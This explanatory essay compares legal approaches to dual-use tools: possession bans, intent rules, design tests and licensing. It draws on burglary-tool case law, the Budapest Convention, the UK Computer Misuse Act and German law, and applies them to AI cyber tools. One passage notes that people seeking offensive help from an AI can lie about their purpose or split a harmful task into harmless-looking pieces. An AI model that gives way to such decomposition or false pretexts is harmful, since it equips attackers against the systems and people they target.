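# Regulating AI cyber tools by intent rather than possession

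## What does regulating by intent mean?

A dual-use tool has substantial lawful uses and substantial criminal ones. A locksmith and a burglar can carry the same set of picks, and a security tester and a criminal hacker can run the same program. To stop the crimes without losing the lawful work, legislators have usually adopted intent-based rules, which punish people who hold, make or supply such a tool for a criminal purpose and leave other holders alone. Many countries apply these rules to burglary tools and hacking software. Governments and AI companies now have to decide whether the same approach can work for AI systems that find and exploit security flaws.

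A locksmith uses lockpicks to help customers who have lost their keys, and a burglar can buy the same set from the same shop. Network scanners, which list the computers that answer on a network and the ports (numbered channels) on which they accept connections, also have both kinds of user. A tester working for a hospital runs a scanner such as nmap to find machines that nobody remembered to protect, while a criminal runs it against the same hospital to find a way in. The hospital's computers receive much the same traffic either way, but the tester has authorisation (the system owner's permission) and plans to use the results differently. *Hacking tool guidance finally appears*, a post from the end of 2007 on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, extended the point to almost every hacking tool its readers could think of, including the general programming language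 Perl.

### Conduct and state of mind

Lawyers divide an offence into a conduct element, what the person did, and a mental element, the state of mind the prosecution must prove. For offences involving tools, the conduct is usually possessing, making or supplying the tool. Possession is an unusual kind of conduct because a person can possess something without doing anything. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for US state legislatures, possession counts as an act only if the holder knowingly obtained or received the thing, or was aware of controlling it for long enough to get rid of it. If a burglar drops a set of lock picks into a stranger's coat pocket, the stranger's possession doesn't count as an act unless the stranger finds the picks and keeps them.

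Knowing that one has a lockpick set is a long way from meaning to burgle with it, and mental elements come in grades. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* gives the Code's four, from most to least culpable: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Some states use their own words for the top grade. In the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability*, a person intends a result when it is that person's "conscious object". English statutes have a longer vocabulary, which includes belief and suspicion. Maddison, Ormerod and colleagues (2024), in *The Crown Court Compendium*, a handbook for judges in England and Wales, set out how a judge should explain most of these words to a jury. Applied to a shopkeeper who sells a lockpick set, they run roughly as follows:

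1. The shopkeeper intends a burglary, and wants it to happen, perhaps for a share of the takings. English law also treats a result as intended when the person does not want it but knows that it is virtually certain, as LexisNexis' *State of mind* explains.
2. The shopkeeper knows that the customer is a burglar. Knowledge means true belief, so a shopkeeper who is sure but mistaken does not know it.
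3. The shopkeeper believes that the customer is a burglar, having realised that no other explanation is reasonable.
4. The shopkeeper is reckless: aware of a risk that the customer will burgle somebody, and unreasonable in taking it.
5. The shopkeeper suspects the customer, thinking burglary a real possibility without being able to prove it. A vague feeling of unease falls short of this.

The order is clearer at the top of the list than at the bottom. The Law Commission, which proposes reforms to the law of England and Wales, ranked knowledge above belief and belief above suspicion in its 2018 review, *Anti Money Laundering the SARS Regime*. Recklessness is harder to place because it depends both on how much risk the person saw and on whether taking it was reasonable. For example, a shopkeeper who thinks one customer in a thousand is a burglar may be acting reasonably, and so not recklessly,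 by staying open.

A shopkeeper may also deliberately avoid finding out. In a 1951 case about a garage, the judge Patrick Devlin distinguished people who avoid asking because they would not like the answer from people who fail to ask what a prudent person would. A jury may treat deliberate avoidance as evidence of knowledge, according to Maddison and colleagues, but carelessness does not amount to knowledge.

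The mental state that a legislature requires for an offence matters a good deal to people who mean no harm. The main UK money laundering offences, for example, require only suspicion that the property came from crime and carry up to 14 years in prison. The Law Commission found that banks and other businesses sent the authorities 634,113 reports of suspicious activity between October 2015 and March 2017. In 27,471 of these, the sender asked for consent to go ahead with a transaction despite suspecting money laundering, and the authorities refused 1,558 of these requests, under 6 per cent. The Commission attributed the number of reports partly to the low threshold and the threat of personal prosecution, and partly to confusion about the rules. A shop or software supplier that risked prosecution on suspicion alone would have a similar reason to protect itself, most likely by turning customers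 away.

### Four ways to control the same tool

A possession ban makes it an offence to hold an item, whatever the holder means to do with it. The prosecution must prove that the defendant had the item and, usually, knew they had it. English firearms law is severe even by this standard, because a person who honestly mistakes a prohibited gun for an antique still commits the offence. A ban applies before any criminal plan exists. Under a ban on lock picks, a burglar caught with them has no defence, but neither does a locksmith, so a ban suits dual-use tools badly unless the legislature adds exceptions for the trade.

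Under an intent-based rule, the prosecution must prove both possession and a criminal purpose, or another guilty state of mind named in the statute. Devlin remarked in the garage case that "no man can prove the state of another man's mind", and courts therefore infer purpose from conduct. They might infer it from lock picks found in a coat pocket at three in the morning along with a list of empty houses, or from a scan of a hospital's network saved next to messages offering to sell access. Some legislatures make this easier with a presumption of intent, which lets a court infer the purpose from possession unless there is evidence to the contrary. The rule can apply before anyone is harmed, but only once the police have found both the tool and some evidence of the plan. It misses burglars who have a plausible story and leave no notes, and it can lead to the conviction of innocent people whose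 circumstances look suspicious.

An intent-based rule is harder to apply to people who supply tools than to people who hold them. Anyone who publishes a popular scanner can be practically certain that a stranger will misuse it, and a software engineer who replied to the Light Blue Touchpaper post said he or she was "100% certain" of this. If the law treats virtually certain results as intended, an honest publisher starts to look like an accomplice. The Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty under which states agree to outlaw hacking and related acts, was drafted with a similar danger in mind. The Council of Europe, the intergovernmental body that sponsored the treaty, says in its explanatory report that general intent is not enough for the offence concerning tools. The person must have the specific, direct intent that somebody use the device to commit a computer crime. Section 3A of the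 UK's Computer Misuse Act sets a lower standard for suppliers, for whom believing that criminal use is likely is enough.

A design test depends on what a tool's maker built it for, or what it mainly suits, regardless of the holder's intentions. The Convention's drafters considered covering only devices designed exclusively for crime, but rejected the idea because prosecutors would hardly ever be able to prove it. They also rejected covering every device and making guilt depend on intent alone. After long debate, they compromised by covering devices "objectively designed, or adapted, primarily" for committing an offence, and they expected that wording by itself to exclude most dual-use tools. The treaty also requires direct intent, so it combines a design test with an intent-based rule.

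A design test applies as soon as somebody makes or sells a tool. It doesn't cover a criminal who uses a tool designed for legitimate work. Without an exception, it also covers a researcher who writes a working attack program to convince a client that a flaw is real. The Convention therefore excludes tools created for authorised testing or for protecting a system.

The remaining option is a licence, or vetted access where a company does the checking. Under either, people get the tool only after someone has checked their identity and stated work. A prosecutor has to prove little more than that the defendant lacked a licence, and a company can turn down a customer without proving anything. The checks can wrongly exclude students and hobbyists who have no employer to vouch for them, and can let in a burglar with a good cover story or a licensed locksmith who later takes up burglary. The security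 company Irregular, in *Navigating Dual-Use* (2024), accepts that any policy on which cyber requests an AI system should refuse will make both kinds of mistake.

| Approach | Lockpick set | Network scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Possession ban | Locksmith and burglar both guilty | Tester and hacker both guilty |
| Intent-based rule | Locksmith free; burglar guilty if the prosecution can prove the purpose | Tester free; hacker guilty if messages, logs or targets reveal the purpose |
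| Design test | Both free, since the maker built the picks to open locks for anyone | Both free, since the author wrote the scanner to map networks |
| Licence or vetted access | Locksmith free with a licence; burglar guilty without one | Tester free with a licence; hacker can still copy a scanner that is already public |

The intent-based rule is the only one of the four that separates the professional from the criminal by what each means to do, but intent is hard to prove. Licensing also works less well for the scanner than for the lockpick set, because someone has to supply each set of steel picks, whereas everyone can copy a program from one public source.

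### Why punish preparation?

Burglary and hacking are already crimes, so a separate offence about tools needs a reason. One reason is that the law of attempts doesn't cover mere preparation. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, which the consultancy Comsure quotes, a person attempts a crime in England and Wales only by doing something "more than merely preparatory" to it. Someone who has bought lock picks, chosen a house and noted when its owners are away has probably not got that far, and without another offence to charge, the police might have to wait for the break-in. A preparatory offence punishes a step towards a crime, such as obtaining the means to commit it, before the crime or an attempt at it has begun.

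For computer crime, the Council of Europe gives a further reason. Hackers often need tools, and their strong incentive to acquire them can create a black market in making and distributing them. The drafters wanted criminal law to act "at the source", as a 1929 treaty had done against currency counterfeiting. This argument is stronger for software than for physical tools, because one program can equip any number of intruders. Prosecutors also have a practical motive, because possession of a tool is often easier to prove than a burglary.

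The objection to punishing someone this early is that nobody has yet suffered harm, and the person holding the tool can still change course. *Risk, pre-emption, and the limits of the criminal law* (Child and Hunt, 2023) describes harm as the usual justification for punishment, and discusses a large literature that claims to trace a shift towards punishing risk. The objection is strongest against a possession ban, which can convict a person who never had a criminal plan to abandon. It is weaker against an intent-based rule, because the defendant has formed a criminal purpose and acted on it by getting the tool. How much weaker depends on how reliably courts can distinguish a criminal purpose from a hobby that looks suspicious. As one safeguard, the Convention lets states require that a person hold several of the forbidden items before possession becomes an offence, because the number is evidence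 of intent.

### What an AI cyber tool can do

A lockpick set is of little use to someone who can't pick locks, but an AI system can supply some of the skill as well as the tool. Irregular listed searching software for vulnerabilities, analysing logs and designing security architecture among the complex tasks that AI systems could perform in 2024, and the systems have become far more capable since. Governments are worried about offensive AI capability, which is the ability of an AI system to find security flaws and exploit them, with or without close human direction. An AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, can do more of that work without a person guiding each step.

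Single requests can be as ambiguous as the scanner. A question about exploiting a heap overflow, a flaw that lets an attacker overwrite part of a program's memory, may come from a researcher or from an organised hacking group. The person asking can lie, for instance by claiming to be testing their own system, or split a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces. In Irregular's example, a port scanner is just a script that counts through a list plus some code that connects to a given port. Other requests are less ambiguous. Non-standard encryption of large parts of a file system usually points to ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

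Irregular also worries that unrestricted access would let people without much expertise do more damage than they otherwise could. However, a company that runs an AI system on its own computers can see each request and follow a customer's requests over months, whereas a shopkeeper sees a single sale. The company can't see requests to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, once someone runs a copy on their own machine.

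## How does the law treat lockpicks and burglary tools?

England and most US states have intent-based rules for lock picks and other burglary tools. But for more than a century before 1968, English law required anyone the police caught at night with housebreaking tools to justify having them or face conviction. American legislatures have mostly required intent, and their courts have had to decide how far the tools themselves can prove it.

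### From lawful excuse to going equipped

Under the Larceny Act 1916, it was an offence to have "any key, picklock, crow, jack, bit, or other implement of house-breaking" at night without a lawful excuse, which the accused had to prove. The prosecution did not need to show that the person planned to break in, although it did under the neighbouring paragraphs about people who carried weapons or blackened their faces. The maximum sentence was five years' penal servitude, or ten for someone with an earlier conviction for a felony or the same offence. The Irish Statute Book's *Larceny Act, 1861* already had the same words about excuse and proof.

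The rule was hard to apply to ordinary keys, which most people carry. English judges considered keys under an earlier Act, in a case that a Ceylon court later reviewed in *Fernando v. Fernando*. Mr Justice Erle thought that any implement capable of use in housebreaking fell within the Act once a jury found that the person had it for that purpose. Mr Justice Maule reasoned that because the Act named keys, a man who had them at night without lawful excuse was guilty, whatever he intended. An innocent person carrying keys was therefore safe on Erle's reading but had to prove an excuse on Maule's.

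Trinidad still had a rule of this kind when its Court of Appeal considered the case of several men with screwdrivers in *Ramroop et al v Herbert* (1966). A magistrate had called on the men to explain the tools and convicted them when they offered no excuse. The appeal judges had no doubt that a screwdriver could be a housebreaking implement, and they confirmed that the burden of proving an excuse was on the men.

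In England, section 25 of the *Theft Act 1968* replaced the old rule with an offence called going equipped. A person commits it by having, away from home, any article for use in a burglary or theft. The 1968 version also covered cheating, which Parliament has since removed. The prosecution must now prove the purpose. The offence is also broader than the old one, because it applies by day as well as by night and covers any article, including a foil-lined bag for shoplifting. The maximum sentence is three years, and the Sentencing Council's *Going equipped for theft or burglary* (2015) gives a range from a discharge to 18 months.

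A tool's design can help prosecutors prove why the defendant had it. Under subsection (3) of the current text, *Going equipped for stealing, etc*, proof that somebody made or adapted an article for burglary or theft, such as a key filed down to fit a neighbour's door, is evidence that the defendant had it for such use. The jury can still decide that the defendant had no criminal plan.

The purpose must also concern a crime that has not happened yet. CLIC's *Going equipped for stealing*, a public legal guide to Hong Kong's nearly identical offence, explains that the defendant must have meant to use the article later. If the police stop a burglar who is on the way home and has no other burglary planned, the burglar is guilty of burglary but not of going equipped.

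### Which tools count in the United States

*Lockpicking Laws in the United States*, an undated survey by the lockpicking hobby group TOOOL, reproduces the wording of most state statutes. Nearly all of them require intent to commit a crime, or knowledge that someone else intends one, but they vary widely in which objects they cover. TOOOL's members often met people who wrongly believed that lock picks were illegal where they lived.

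| State | Tools covered | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| California | A list that includes picklocks, crowbars and screwdrivers, plus any "other instrument or tool" | Intent to break in or enter |
| New York | Anything "adapted, designed or commonly used" for forcible entry or theft | Intent to use it for such a crime, or knowledge that someone else intends to |
| Florida | Any tool, machine or implement | Intent to use it, or let someone use it, for burglary or trespass |
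| Texas | Only things specially designed, made or adapted for crime | Intent to use it in an offence |
| Oklahoma | Any three of sledge hammer, pry bar, punches, chisel and bolt cutters, in the hands of a convicted burglar | Intent to use them in a crime, or knowledge that someone will |

A list of burglary tools gives people warning about particular tools, but thieves also use tools that aren't on it. In *People v. Gordon* (2001), a California appeal court decided that pieces of spark plug, which can break a car window, were too unlike the listed tools to count as burglary tools. The legislature added them to the list the following year. In 2008 it added bump keys, which are specially cut to open common locks. The current text, as quoted by the law firm Shouse Law Group, also includes key programming devices and signal extenders.

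"Commonly used" wording never needs updating, but it covers almost everything in a toolbox. In *State v. Lake* (1984), the Missouri Court of Appeals treated any tool suitable for burglary as meeting the requirement, even if its maker designed it for lawful work. The Massachusetts phrase "adapted and designed" looks narrower, but the state's model jury instruction, *Possession of Burglarious Tools* (2009), requires only that the defendant could reasonably use the tool to break in. Screwdrivers and kitchen knives can qualify. The definition of a tool excludes very little in these states, so the prosecution's case depends on the mental element.

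The exact wording of that element can decide a case. A California teenager used pliers to cut the security tag from a pair of jeans in a Sears store, put the jeans in a backpack and walked out. In *In re H.W.* (2019), the California Supreme Court assumed that the pliers counted as a tool but still overturned the finding that the teenager had possessed burglary tools. The statute requires an intent to break into or otherwise enter a building, and the teenager had meant to use the pliers only on the tag. The court contrasted this with Virginia's statute, under which an intent to steal is enough.

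Some states also regulate sellers. California sellers of lock picks must record the buyer's name, address and identity document number, and keep the record for a year. Illinois makes it an offence to knowingly sell a bump key, or a pick specifically made for breaking in, even if the seller does not intend the buyer to use it for burglary.

### When the statute leaves intent out

A few legislatures wrote statutes that did not clearly require intent, and judges had to decide whether to add that requirement. New Mexico's 1925 Act punished possession of burglary tools "under circumstances evincing an intent" to use them in a crime. Harley Lawson, who was sentenced to eight to ten years, argued that the Act required the state to prove only suspicious circumstances, and that judges would create a new crime each time they decided which circumstances were enough.

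In *State v. Lawson* (1955), the New Mexico Supreme Court rejected that reading and upheld the conviction. It reasoned that a statutory crime requires criminal intent unless the legislature clearly provides otherwise, which it had not done here. The court therefore read the phrase about circumstances as describing how the state may prove intent. Because intent was an element of the crime, Lawson's constitutional objections failed.

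Kansas's 1907 statute did not mention intent. Anyone who knowingly had an instrument "designed or commonly used" for breaking into a building faced one to three years in prison. No case under the statute reached the Kansas Supreme Court until *State v. Hart* (1967). Citing *Lawson* and a 1936 Missouri case, the court read an intent requirement into the statute, because without one an "honest workman" could go to prison for owning ordinary tools. The state must show that the defendant meant to use the tools for burglary when an opportunity arose, but it need not specify a house or date.

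This reading also defeated the objection that the statute was too vague for people to know what it prohibited. Hart had argued that the legislature must have meant only specially made burglars' equipment. The court disagreed and held that an ordinary tool is enough if the holder intends to use it for burglary. The intent requirement therefore protects workers who carry tools for their jobs, even though the statute can cover any of those tools.

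### Virginia's presumption

The Code of Virginia's *Possession of burglarious tools, etc* makes it a felony to have "any tools, implements or outfit" with intent to commit burglary, robbery or larceny. It also makes possession of "such burglarious tools" by anyone except a licensed dealer prima facie evidence of that intent, meaning sufficient proof unless rebutted. Read literally, this would make owning a screwdriver evidence of criminal intent.

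The Virginia courts avoid this by giving the two sentences different scopes. The Court of Appeals of Virginia, in *Shakil Edwards v. Commonwealth of Virginia* (2009), traced the problem to careless drafting. The nineteenth-century statute covered only tools "known as burglars' tools", so "such" in the second sentence referred back to them. A 1919 revision deleted the phrase from the first sentence and left "such" with nothing to refer to. Since then the offence has covered any tool, but the presumption has covered only burglarious ones. The state's Supreme Court justified the presumption in 1953 on the ground that someone on a lawful errand rarely carries a combination of tools suited to getting past any ordinary barrier to a building or safe. That reasoning does not apply to a single everyday object, which people usually carry for lawful reasons.

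John Ray Moss stole a ring of vending-machine keys from an employer and admitted using them to steal coins. In *John Ray Moss v. Commonwealth of Virginia* (1999), the Court of Appeals held that the keys were not inherently burglarious, so the prosecution had to prove intent without relying on the presumption. Moss's admission allowed it to do so.

Ordinary tools can still trigger the presumption when they are found together. In *Ralph Hagy, a/k/a Ronald Gene Hagy v CW* (2001), police found crowbars, screwdrivers, pliers and a "slim jim", which opens locked cars, in a vehicle carrying Hagy and two of his relatives. One of the men said they worked in construction. The Court of Appeals accepted that each tool had a lawful use but noted that the car contained no hammers, saws, levels or tape measures. Because every tool was good for prying things open, the court treated the collection as burglarious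 and applied the presumption. The evidence also showed that one of the men had been changing large amounts of coins after thefts from nearby vending machines, and that a screwdriver had paint on it in the colour used on Coca-Cola machines.

Edwards, by contrast, admitted carrying an empty purse into a department store to fill with stolen clothes. The Court of Appeals reversed the burglary-tools conviction because a purse was not a tool, an implement or an outfit, whatever its owner planned. The judges had warned in an earlier case that a broader reading would make every act of shoplifting with a coat or pocket a felony.

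The presumption is a greater risk for lockpickers because even one of their tools looks like a burglary tool. The statute exempts licensed dealers, but TOOOL reports that its lawyers could find no definition of "licensed dealer." Nevada's version exempts tradespeople only in an established shop open to public view. As written, this leaves out a locksmith driving to a customer's house.

### Constitutional limits on presuming intent

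The US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits when legislatures can let juries presume one fact from proof of another. In *Tot v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court considered a federal law that applied to people convicted of violent crimes. If such a person possessed a gun, the jury could presume that it had crossed state lines and that the person had received it after the law took effect in 1938. The Court struck down the presumption because it found no rational connection between possessing a gun and either conclusion. The government argued that defendants knew best where their guns came from. The Court replied that defendants nearly always know the facts at least as well as prosecutors, so the argument would justify making every defendant disprove the charge.

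*Tot* left open how strong the connection had to be. In *Leary v. United States* (1969), a case about a presumption concerning smuggled marijuana, the U.S. Supreme Court required "substantial assurance" that the presumed fact was more likely than not to follow from the proved one. Most people carrying a screwdriver are plainly not burglars. For lock picks, a court would have to compare how many burglars carry them with how many locksmiths and hobbyists do.

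In *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished presumptions that jurors may use from presumptions they must use. Police had stopped a car for speeding and seen two large handguns sticking out of a 16-year-old girl's handbag. New York law allowed jurors to infer that everyone in the car possessed the guns, and they convicted the girl and the three men with her. The Supreme Court upheld the men's convictions by five votes to four. The trial judge had told jurors that they could ignore the presumption even if the defendants offered no evidence, so the Court treated it as a permissive inference and asked only whether it was rational on the facts of the case. The majority thought it unlikely that a girl travelling with three adult men was the sole owner of two heavy guns.

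A mandatory presumption, which jurors must apply unless the defendant produces evidence against it, faces a stricter test because it can relieve the prosecution of its burden of proof. In 1979, in *Sandstrom v. Montana*, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected an instruction that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts, because jurors might have taken it as an order to find intent. The Court later explained in *Carella v. California* that courts must consider how reasonable jurors could have understood the whole instruction, so a judge's choice of words can decide whether a conviction stands.

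State courts have preserved burglary-tool presumptions by limiting their effect. In *State v. Stone* (1976), the Washington Court of Appeals upheld a clause, by then repealed, that was almost identical to Nevada's, because the state still had to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt. Nevada's courts forbid judges to direct the jury to find the presumed fact. Virginia's version comes closer to shifting the burden of proof. Its courts hold that this burden stays with the prosecution, but that the burden of explaining the tools passes to the defendant.

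### How prosecutors prove intent

The evidence of intent is usually circumstantial. In 2005, an officer in Crescent City, California, tried to stop John Southard for speeding. Southard drove off, abandoned the car and hid in a swamp. The car contained a crowbar, boltcutters, a sledge hammer, a ski mask, three walkie-talkies, binoculars and a bundle of more than 100 keys. Nobody linked Southard to a burglary, and the judge at the preliminary hearing refused to send the burglary tools charge to trial because there was too little evidence of intent. The prosecutor brought the charge again, and a jury convicted him.

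In *People v. Southard* (2007), the California Court of Appeal relied on four circumstances to uphold the conviction:

- Southard had items, such as the ski mask, that were not burglary tools but that burglars commonly use.
- Southard fled from the police.
- The tools were in a car instead of a workshop or garage.
- Southard later asked the district attorney's office to return the "burglary tools".

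Some of the evidence is stronger than the rest. Many plumbers and builders keep tools in a vehicle. Southard told the police that the flight was because of a suspended driving licence, although the defence produced no evidence of the suspension. The prosecutor who heard the request for the "burglary tools" thought it was a joke, and the court left the jury to decide what the remark meant. The mask, the radios and the keys are harder to explain, and they make a better case together than any one would alone.

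The conviction in *Lake* failed, although the circumstances looked worse in some respects. At about one in the morning, a resident at a St Louis County apartment complex saw a man get out of a parked van, walk around the side of the building and return. Police found a pry bar, screwdrivers, gloves and a flashlight in the van. The passenger, James Graham, was wanted for burglary, and the defendant, who was at the wheel, had previous convictions. The defendant testified that Graham had asked for a lift, that they had got lost and that the van was overheating. Officers searched the area and found no sign of a completed or attempted break-in.

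The Missouri Court of Appeals concluded that the evidence showed a man sitting at night, in a neighbourhood where he did not live, with tools that a burglar could use. It refused to presume that a convicted felon with car-repair tools intends a burglary, and it vacated the conviction because no other evidence showed what the driver intended. Graham's walk did not show the driver's intent either, since no witness saw Graham try a door or window. Unlike Southard, the driver had no mask or radios, had not fled and had said nothing incriminating. Knowing that Graham planned a burglary would also have been enough under Missouri law, but the state had not proved that Graham had such a plan.

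Courts also treat criminal records inconsistently. In *Hart*, the Kansas Supreme Court allowed the jury to hear about the defendant's earlier burglary conviction as evidence of intent. A record can make it more likely that someone intended to commit burglary, but using it as evidence means that a former burglar takes a greater legal risk than other people by carrying the same crowbar.

Police can arrest someone for possessing burglary tools on much less evidence than a jury needs to convict. Officers in Concordia, Kansas, arrested Hart after they saw him carry something under his coat into a gap between two houses and return without it, and found a new sledge hammer in the bushes there. The hammer was worth less than $9, and nobody proved that Hart had stolen it. The Kansas Supreme Court nevertheless held that the officers had probable cause to arrest him for possessing burglary tools, because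 burglars commonly use such hammers and had used them in recent burglaries in the area. The tools officers found afterwards, including a lockpick and crowbars in Hart's car, supplied much of the evidence at trial.

Officers can also testify to help prove the offence they chose to arrest for. The officer who searched Southard's car testified that each item was legal but that together they would be useful for breaking into a building. In another case, described by the California Court of Appeal (2014), a trial judge let a deputy with seven years' experience give the opinion that a defendant's belongings were burglary tools, as evidence of intent. A jury may reject such testimony, but a defendant who owns the tools for an innocent hobby still has to answer it.

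Greg Hill & Associates, a California criminal defence firm with an obvious interest in the subject, says it has seen several cases in which prosecutors charged clients merely for having a screwdriver, a razor blade or a slim jim. The law does not permit a conviction on that evidence, but a person can still be arrested and tried. The police found the driver in *Lake* in July 1983, and the appeal court did not throw out the conviction until December 1984.

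## When is a hacking tool illegal?

Hacking-tool laws rarely prohibit a program outright. Most punish people who make, supply or obtain one for a criminal purpose, much as burglary-tool laws do. They differ over whether the program must be designed for crime, and over how sure a supplier must be that someone will misuse it. Many follow the wording of a single treaty article.

### The treaty wording

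Article 6 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, also known as the Budapest Convention, requires states to make it a crime to produce, sell, import, distribute, make available or obtain for use a program "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime. Computer crime here means four other offences in the treaty: accessing a computer, intercepting private communications, interfering with data and seriously hindering a computer system. The person must act "without right" and intend somebody to use the program for one of these offences. Possessing such a program with the same intent is also an offence.

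The article also covers passwords, access codes and similar data, but it applies no design test to them. An employee's office password is not designed for crime, so whether a person who sells it is guilty depends on their intent and their right to sell it.

According to the Council of Europe, "making available" a hacking tool includes placing it online for others and compiling hyperlinks that help people reach it. Someone who runs a page of links to viruses can therefore commit the offence without storing any copies, if they intend visitors to use the viruses for crime.

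The second paragraph of Article 6 excludes people who act for some purpose other than committing an offence, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". The drafters' explanation mentions only tools created for testing, but the exclusion is wider because it depends on the purpose of the person's act. A tester who downloads a real virus to see whether a client's defences stop it does not commit the offence, even though somebody wrote the virus for crime.

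The third paragraph of Article 6 also lets states opt out of everything in the article except the ban on selling, distributing or making available passwords and access data. A country could therefore join the Convention without having any offence that covers programs. The United States opted out in part, for tools made to damage data or disrupt systems. The Convention also does not require states to punish attempts to commit the Article 6 offence, although it does for several other offences.

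The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) set member states a stricter minimum. Article 7, *Tools used for committing offences*, repeats the Convention's words about programs and passwords but has no opt-out, except that states may leave minor cases unpunished. It does not require them to punish possession. The exclusion for testers comes from the definition of "without right", which refers to conduct that the system's owner has not authorised, and from the recitals, not from the article itself. The recitals, which are introductory paragraphs explaining the law's aims, state that a tool particularly suitable for crime may still have a legitimate origin, so the offence requires direct intent.

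Article 11 of the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, contains nearly the same offence as the Budapest Convention, including the "primarily" wording, the exclusion for authorised testing and the opt-out. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) recommended that the EU join the UN convention. The Budapest wording could therefore spread to countries that never joined the Budapest Convention.

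### Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act

The UK discussed the "designed or adapted primarily" test and rejected it, according to *EU considers hacking tools offences* (2012), a post by Jisc, which runs the British universities' computer network. Jisc objected that the test depends on what the original designer wanted, which may be impossible to find out, when the person who supplies or uses the tool matters more. It said the test would miss legitimate tools such as ping, which checks whether a computer is answering, and DNS, which translates web names into numerical addresses, though attackers have used both to overwhelm websites.

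Section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies to "any article", including any program or data in electronic form. Parliament passed the section in 2006, and it came into force in Scotland in 2007 and in the rest of the UK in 2008. Its three offences all refer to crimes under other sections of the Act: unauthorised access to a computer, unauthorised acts that impair its operation, and unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage.

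Subsection (1) covers anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply an article, intending it to be used to commit one of those crimes or to assist in one. It applies even if nobody goes on to commit the crime. Because assistance is enough, a scanner that only finds vulnerable computers is covered if its author wrote it to choose victims.

Subsection (2) covers anyone who supplies an article, or offers to, "believing that it is likely to be used" in such a crime, even if they don't want it to be. A lecturer who hands out an attack program for a good educational reason, but believes that a student will probably use it to break into somebody's account, meets the definition. The subsection doesn't mention making or adapting an article, so a researcher who writes a dangerous program and keeps it private does not commit this offence, whatever they believe about its likely use.

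Until 2015, subsection (3) applied only to people who obtained an article with a view to its being supplied for use in crime, such as dealers building up stock. It did not cover a hacker who downloaded a program for their own attack. *Section 42* of the Serious Crime Act 2015 extended it to people who obtain an article intending to use it themselves. According to the government's explanatory note, the reason was that the EU Directive required member states to punish "procurement for use", and British law already met the rest of Article 7.

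None of the three subsections mentions possession. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, *Computer Misuse Act*, states that possession alone is not an offence. The intent must exist when the person makes, supplies or obtains the tool. A tester who downloads an attack program for work and a year later decides to use it against a former employer has not committed the subsection (3) offence, because they had no such intent when they downloaded it. The law on going equipped for burglary is wider here, since it covers a person who has a crowbar with criminal intent, however they got it.

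Fraud law can fill some of the gap. Under the Fraud Act 2006, possessing a program for use in fraud, such as one that copies a bank's login page, carries up to five years in prison, and making or supplying one carries up to ten. The maximum under section 3A is two years.

Section 3A has no defence for security testers. They rely instead on authorised access not being a crime under the Act, so a person who supplies a program for authorised tests does not intend a crime. This works well when the supplier knows the users, but less well when someone publishes a program for strangers, some of whom may have no authorisation.

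### What prosecutors mean by "likely"

The Act does not define "likely". The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to look at what the article does and at how much thought the suspect gave to who would use it. Its example is whether the suspect circulated the article to "a closed and vetted list of IT security professionals" or posted it openly. Mere suspicion of criminal use is not enough. Prosecutors should also ask:

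- whether the developer made the article "primarily, deliberately and for the sole purpose" of committing an offence under the Act
- whether it is available commercially on a wide scale, through legitimate channels
- whether many people use it for legitimate purposes
- whether it has a substantial installation base, meaning a large number of computers that already run it
- how the context in which somebody used it for crime compares with its original purpose.

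Parliament left the design test out of section 3A, but the first question partly restores it. The wording also blurs the difference between a primary and a sole purpose, since a program written primarily for crime may have other uses. If prosecutors require a sole criminal purpose, very few programs will qualify.

The questions about sales and installations favour established products. A company that sells a testing suite to thousands of businesses can answer them easily, but a researcher who has just released a free program has no sales channel or installed copies, even if the program does the same job. The researcher's best evidence is the thought they gave to their users, so a note of why they published the program and who they expected to download it could matter a good deal.

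The last question is hard to reconcile with the offence. Someone's later use of a program can show what it is good for, but a supplier's guilt depends on what they believed when they supplied it. The guidance only helps prosecutors decide whether to bring a charge, and a jury could interpret "likely" differently.

### Germany's purpose test

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code, in force since August 2007, covers preparing to spy on or intercept other people's data. It punishes anyone who does so by producing, obtaining, selling, distributing or making available passwords, or programs "whose purpose" is such a crime. Related sections extend it to preparing to alter data or sabotage computers. The maximum sentence was originally one year. A person escapes punishment if they voluntarily give up the plan, avert the danger they created, and either destroy the tool or hand it in.

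The wording worried security professionals, because a program can have many purposes. The federal government first said that crime need not be a program's only purpose. After the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, questioned its breadth, the government answered that the bill did not cover dual-use tools. The parliamentary legal committee then recorded that "purpose" should follow the Budapest Convention, so that the law would cover only programs made primarily for crime. Parliament passed the bill without adding any of these explanations to the text.

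Three people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which decided their cases in BVerfG's *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009):

- The manager of a security company said that its testers needed both dual-use tools and malicious programs from anonymous hacker forums.
- A computer science professor in Berlin gave students analysis tools such as nmap, some of them through a public homepage, and had heard that a few students misused them.
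- A Linux user feared that merely installing nmap was a crime.

The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that nobody could assign a program a single clear purpose, because its purpose depends on the situation in which it is used. The German Informatics Society agreed and added that universities and testers needed attack programs.

The court refused to admit the complaints because the complainants' work fell outside the offence, which was close to the result they wanted. It held that the offence covers a program only if somebody developed or modified it with the intention of using it for the listed crimes. That intention must also be visible from outside, either in the program itself or in the way the maker sells it, for instance through advertising plainly aimed at illegal uses. The court left the ordinary criminal courts to decide what else would count.

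A program does not fall under section 202c merely because it is suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime. The court relied first on dictionaries, which define a purpose as something a person aims at. It then compared section 202c with the law on counterfeiting equipment, where the legislature had expressly used the word "suitable". Even under that law, commentators exclude a good colour copier, which can print banknotes but has other uses. A suitability test would therefore go beyond the wording of section 202c, and the German constitution forbids courts to extend a criminal offence in that way.

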